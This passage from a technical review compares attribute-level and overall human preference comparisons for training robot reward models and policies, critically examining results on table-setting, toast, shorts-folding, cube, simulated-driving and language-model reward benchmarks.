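| Setting a table | 325 | 5 | 1,625 |
| Plating toast | 295 | 5 | 1,492 |
| Folding shorts | 239 | 10 | 1,336 |
| Cube in a bowl | 250 | 3 | 800 |

Torne and colleagues found it too expensive to collect equal numbers of overall and attribute answers for the shorts. Raters gave 1,336 overall answers and, if they judged all ten attributes for every pair, 2,390 attribute answers.

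Two other policies used no comparisons. One imitated the original demonstrations, and the other, called filtered imitation, also imitated the robot's own successful attempts. The table shows the success rates.

| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Filtered imitation | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall score, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
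| Overall score, similar number of answers | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

Freeform Preference Learning did best on every task. The 38-point improvement that Torne and colleagues emphasise is over filtered imitation, the second-best method on average. Freeform Preference Learning beat the two methods that learn one overall score by 41 and 42 points.

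Torne and colleagues explain the difference with the toast task. In one attempt, the robot may pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another, it may use the spatula properly but drop the toast. Raters may be inconsistent about which attempt is better overall, but they can easily judge hygiene and plating separately. The results fit this explanation, since the policy trained on 295 overall comparisons never succeeded with the toast, and five times as many comparisons raised its success rate only to 10%.

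### How certain are the real-robot results?

Each method had about 20 trials per task. On the toast task, Freeform Preference Learning succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the larger overall-score version in 2. If the two policies were equally good, a gap this wide would occur about once in 4,000 experiments. On the shorts task, the counts were 11 and 6, and a gap that size would occur by chance about 20% of the time. The 94% result for setting the table isn't a possible share of 20 trials, so the results for that task appear to include partial credit, and the same calculation doesn't apply to them.

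These calculations account only for chance variation in the trials. They don't show how much the results would change if the researchers collected new answers or retrained the policies.

The cube task also exaggerates the advantage. The robot has to use whichever bowl the researchers request by asking for a high score on an attribute such as "orange bowl". An overall score gives them no way to specify a bowl. Choosing at random would be right a third of the time, and the four alternatives were right between 19% and 43% of the time. The task is a good test of whether users can steer the robot, but it doesn't show that overall comparisons are worse when the goal stays the same.

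On the other three tasks, Freeform Preference Learning averages 73% success, compared with 40% for filtered imitation and 30% and 39% for the two overall scores. Its advantage is still large, but extra overall comparisons look more useful than in the four-task average. They raised success on all three of these tasks, and success fell only on the cube task.

### Some of the attributes are steps of the task

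The attributes in these tests often describe parts of the job instead of competing qualities such as speed and care. For the shorts, six of the ten attributes cover the quality and wrinkles of the first, second and third folds. For the table, four of the five cover the placement of the large plate, small plate, cup and cutlery.

Suppose the robot makes a perfect first fold and ruins the third, then on another attempt ruins the first and makes a perfect third. An overall comparison records only which attempt the rater preferred, while comparing each fold separately shows which part of each attempt to copy. This makes it easier to work out which moments in a long recording deserve credit, and it would help even if everyone agreed on how to trade off speed against care.

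One example from the table task supports this explanation. When Torne and colleagues plotted the learned rewards over an attempt, the reward for each item rose around the time the robot placed it, while the overall reward jumped near the end, when the robot wasn't completing any major step. The plot covers one recording and only some of the attributes, so it illustrates the explanation but doesn't test it.

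If the benefit comes mainly from dividing the task, a simpler signal might provide much of it. A rater could mark each fold as a success or a failure instead of comparing recordings. Filtered imitation used success labels, but it had no separate reward for each step.

Raters also had less freedom than the method's name suggests. In describing their data collection, Torne and colleagues list the table, shorts and cube among the tasks with attributes fixed in advance, and say that only the toast raters wrote their own. Elsewhere, however, they describe raters writing attributes for the shorts, focusing first on whether the robot made each fold and then, as it improved, on wrinkles and final alignment. Toast is therefore the only task where raters clearly wrote their own attributes, although it is also where the method had its largest lead over the overall scores.

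### How the policy uses the scores

The simulated tasks test the choice of score separately from the choice of policy training. In object rearrangement, the robot must put bread and then a can into the right boxes without dropping either. The researchers trained each method with three random seeds, and the table shows the average success rate and its standard error.

| Score | Reward-conditioned policy | Weighted imitation |
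|---|---|---|
| Attribute scores | 84% ± 9 | 18% ± 8 |
| Overall score, same number of pairs | 73% ± 4 | Not reported |
| Overall score, similar number of answers | 79% ± 6 | Not reported |

With the same policy training and a similar number of answers, attribute scores led by 5 points, well within the margin of error. The policy training method made a much bigger difference. Success fell from 84% to 18% with weighted imitation, even though the scores came from the same kind of reward model. This method averaged the attribute scores and gave more weight to recordings with a high average.

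Averaging may hide useful information. If one attempt places the bread perfectly and drops the can, and another does the reverse, both can have the same average. A reward-conditioned policy can use the difference. But the two columns also use different training algorithms, so averaging may not have caused the drop in performance. A clearer test would give a reward-conditioned policy only the average of the attribute scores. If it still did well, the advantage would come from better answers; otherwise, it would come from keeping the scores separate.

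The researchers also tried a version of Amin and colleagues' signal, based on success and time, which had a 17% success rate. The stored data contained few complete successes, which put that signal at a disadvantage. Amin and colleagues used hundreds of new attempts and human corrections on each task, so the result is weak evidence of how their full method would compare.

### Fast trips to the other peg

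The other simulated task tests whether a policy can combine qualities that never appear together in its demonstrations. The robot has to put a nut on the right-hand one of two pegs, and the two attributes are speed and choice of peg. The demonstrations include fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right.

When asked for high speed and the right peg, the policy from Freeform Preference Learning succeeded every time and was faster than any right-peg demonstration. Its average time was 253, compared with 396 and 392 for the two overall-score policies, which succeeded 89% and 95% of the time. The advantage is mainly in speed. It is large compared with the differences between training runs and is the best evidence that separate scores can produce a new combination of qualities.

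The researchers then tried to get the same policies to use the left peg instead. They write that only Freeform Preference Learning could be steered this way, but their results are less clear.

| Method | Success, right peg | Success, left peg | Time, left peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 73% | 27% | 330 |
| Success and time | 89% | 9% | 318 |
| Overall score, same number of pairs | 89% | 97% | 377 |
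| Overall score, similar number of answers | 95% | 96% | 391 |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 100% | 100% | 242 |

The overall-score policies used the right peg 95% of the time in one test and the left peg 96% of the time in the other, so their target score or some other input must have changed between the tests. For imitation, the two rates add up to 100%, as we would expect if nothing changed. The most likely explanation is that the researchers asked for a low overall score to get the left peg, since raters preferred the right one.

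This would also explain why those policies were slow. If raters prefer fast attempts to slow ones, the lowest overall score belongs to a slow trip to the left peg. A user can change the peg by lowering the score, but can't request the left peg and high speed together. The experiment therefore shows that an overall score gives the user some control, but less than separate attributes do. An overall score is even less useful with three bowls, because one of them would have to be in the middle of the scale.

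### How long the answers take

Torne and colleagues report that raters gave attribute answers about 1.85 times as fast as overall answers. This speedup per answer is possible because a rater watches two videos once and then answers several questions about them, so it doesn't mean that raters finish each pair faster.

In the toast task, Freeform Preference Learning used 295 pairs, and raters gave about five attribute answers for each. If an overall comparison takes 1.85 times as long as one attribute answer, labeling these pairs took about as long as 800 overall comparisons (295 × 5 ÷ 1.85). The two overall-score versions used 295 and 1,492 comparisons, so one had much less rater time than Freeform Preference Learning and the other had nearly twice as much. They succeeded 0% and 10% of the time. A version with equal rater time would probably have a similar success rate, far below Freeform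 Preference Learning's 70%.

The shorts come closest to a test with equal time. If the time saving is the same with ten attributes as with five, labeling 239 pairs on ten attributes took about as long as making 1,290 overall comparisons. The larger overall version used 1,336. The success rates were 55% and 30%, and this difference is the one that could most easily be due to chance.

More questions can also tire people. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), a project on the design of public space, raters compared pairs of images on six criteria. Showing all six at once increased fatigue, so the researchers showed three at random for each pair. A robot project could do the same, but each attribute would have answers for only half of the pairs.

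Some evidence suggests that the extra questions aren't a great burden. Basu and colleagues asked participants which attribute was most responsible for each choice. In their pilot study, participants gave an average rating of 6 out of 7 to the statement that this question made the comparison easier. Participants in the main study also reported a better experience training the robot this way. They chose from a fixed list of attributes, which takes less thought than inventing names.

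### Choosing among mixtures of driving policies

Bhatia and colleagues have people compare a few finished policies instead of training a reward model. Their method can choose a mixture that switches between policies at random. With overall comparisons, they choose the von Neumann winner, the mixture that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Such a mixture always exists, even when majority preferences are circular.

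This method assumes that a mixture's chance of winning is the average of its parts' chances (linearity). Suppose 60% of people prefer a comfortable driving policy to a fast one. Under this assumption, an equal mixture of the two should beat the comfortable policy in ½ × 50% + ½ × 40% = 45% of comparisons. In the paper's example, however, most people prefer the mixture to either policy because it does acceptably well on both comfort and speed.

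Bhatia and colleagues therefore ask people about each attribute separately and assume linearity only within an attribute. For mixtures $\pi$ and $\pi'$, let $\mathbf{P}(\pi, \pi')$ be the list of shares of people who prefer $\pi$ on each attribute. The designer chooses a target set $S$ of acceptable lists, such as "at least 40% on both comfort and speed". The Blackwell winner, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, is the mixture that comes closest to this target against its worst opponent:

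$$\pi^* = \arg\min_\pi \max_{\pi'} \rho\big(\mathbf{P}(\pi, \pi'), S\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the distance from the target set. In the driving study, this distance is the largest shortfall on any attribute.

For example, suppose a careful policy for the cup beats a fast one on care in 90% of comparisons and loses on speed in 90%. The target is 40% on both. If the robot always uses the careful policy, it wins 10% of the speed comparisons against the fast one, a shortfall of 30 points. An equal mixture of the two policies wins 30% on its weaker attribute against either policy, a shortfall of 10 points. No other mixture does better, so the equal mixture is the Blackwell winner.

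A target set can reproduce any weighted sum of attributes, and some target sets have no equivalent weighted sum. Bhatia and colleagues also prove that with $d$ policies and $k$ attributes, the number of answers needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $d^2k/\epsilon^2$, so five attributes need about five times as many answers as one overall question. Computing the solution is a convex problem if the target set is convex, so a computer can solve it reliably.

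### What drivers' passengers preferred

Bhatia and colleagues wrote five driving policies for a simulated car. Policy A drove slowly in the right-hand lane, B drove fast in the left-hand lane, C was conservative, D steered towards other cars, and E kept to the centre lane and overtook when it could. Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared all ten pairs. They judged which policy in each pair was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide, and then which they would choose for their own journey.

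Policy C won the overall comparisons. It also won with all nine sets of weights that the researchers used to combine the attribute answers, including weights that participants reported and weights fitted to the overall answers. Asking about attributes therefore did not change which policy won, as long as the researchers combined the answers with a weighted sum.

The target sets produced different Blackwell winners. The first set required at least 40% on collision risk, 20% on quickness and 30% on each of the other attributes. Its winner, R1, used all five policies, with C and E each used about 30% of the time. The second set required at least 25% on every attribute, and the shares for low aggression and low collision risk had to add up to at least 90%. Its winner, R2, used E 65% of the time and C 31% of the time. The car drew a new policy at random every 18 steps.

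In a second round, 41 people compared R1 and R2 with the original policies. R2 beat C with 66% of the vote, but R1 lost to C with 29%. The one-sided p-value for R2's win is 0.03. The researchers would have counted a win for either mixture as success, which doubles the chance of a lucky result. A standard correction for this raises the p-value to about 0.06. R2 also only tied with policy E, winning 51% of the vote.

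The answers about attributes raise a further problem. If linearity holds within each attribute, the first group's answers predict how R1 and R2 compare with C. The table shows these predictions next to the second group's answers.

| Share who chose the mixture over C | R1, predicted | R1, actual | R2, predicted | R2, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 44% | 22% | 45% | 66% |
| More predictable | 45% | 32% | 44% | 61% |
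| Quicker | 47% | 76% | 43% | 44% |
| More conservative | 44% | 20% | 44% | 71% |
| Lower collision risk | 44% | 32% | 45% | 59% |

Most of the predictions are far off. None of the other four policies beat C on aggression in the first round, so no mixture should have either, but 66% of people found R2 less aggressive than C. With 41 people, prediction errors of 10 points are common, but several here exceed 20. The second group may have judged differently from the first, or the random switches may have produced unusually smooth drives for R2 and rough ones for R1. Or people may judge a mixture as a new style of driving, in which case linearity fails for attributes as well as for overall preferences.

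The study shows that the winner of the overall comparisons isn't always the behaviour people like best. It is much weaker evidence that attribute comparisons reliably find a better one, since the same answers also led to R1. The result depended on a target set that the researchers chose, and they leave open how to choose one automatically. Participants answered the overall question after five questions about attributes, so their overall answers may differ from those of people who hadn't just thought about collisions and predictability.

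### Using both kinds of answer

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, trained a reward model on overall and attribute comparisons together. The loss is a weighted average of the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{overall}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attributes}},$$

where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. The overall score is a weighted sum of rewards for individual attributes. People also say which attributes mattered to their choice.

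The method then creates extra training examples by assuming that any attribute a person didn't mention was irrelevant. If someone prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape, they should still prefer it if the two mushrooms swapped weights. With three unmentioned attributes, there are seven ways to swap some or all of them, so one answer produces eight examples. The assumption can fail when several unmentioned attributes each matter a little, because together they might reverse the choice.

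In tests on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, the combined method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than a model trained only on overall choices. It also did better than a version that used only the extra examples. A user study with mushrooms found no significant increase in effort. That result may not apply to robots, because a mushroom has a few known attributes and takes a moment to inspect, while a rater may have to watch a robot for a minute to judge how carefully it handled the plates.

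Research on language models also suggests that the two kinds of data work well together. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network with two outputs, an overall score learned from pairwise choices and a set of attribute scores learned from numerical ratings. On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models judge chatbot replies, a small model scored 64.2 when trained only on overall choices and 55.8 when trained only on attribute ratings. After joint training, the overall output scored 71.0 and the average of the attribute outputs scored 65.4. The weaker result for attributes alone may partly reflect the amount of data, since there were 20,000 attribute examples and 40,000 overall ones. Combining the scores of two separately trained models was less reliable, and did worse than the overall score alone when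 used to select the best of many replies. In joint training, each kind of data improves the layers that both outputs share. For robots, this is a reason to keep some overall comparisons, although attribute comparisons may not behave like the numerical ratings used here.

### Comparisons that are still missing

A fairer test for robots would give each method the same amount of raters' time and train several policies from separate sets of answers. It should also give clear instructions to the raters who compare overall quality. Torne and colleagues asked about "overall quality", which leaves each rater to decide whether dropped toast is worse than unhygienic toast. Telling raters that dropping the toast is always worse might make their overall comparisons much more consistent. Amin and colleagues gave their raters similarly specific rules for judging success.

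The robot experiments also don't separate the effect of asking about attributes from the effect of letting people name them. A study could test this by having one group of raters write their own attributes and another use an engineer's list, with the same robot and policy training. Raters who write their own may include something the engineer forgot, such as hygiene, but they may also spread their answers across many rarely used labels.

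Torne and colleagues measured success, speed and control, while Bhatia and colleagues asked people which behaviour they would choose. A blind comparison of the finished robots by people who hadn't provided any training answers would test quality more directly, especially when the attributes conflict. *TacStyle* (2026), a method for adjusting how robots use touch, treats each style as a single scale. Its limitations section lists requests such as "wipe firmly but slowly" and studies with real users as work still to be done.
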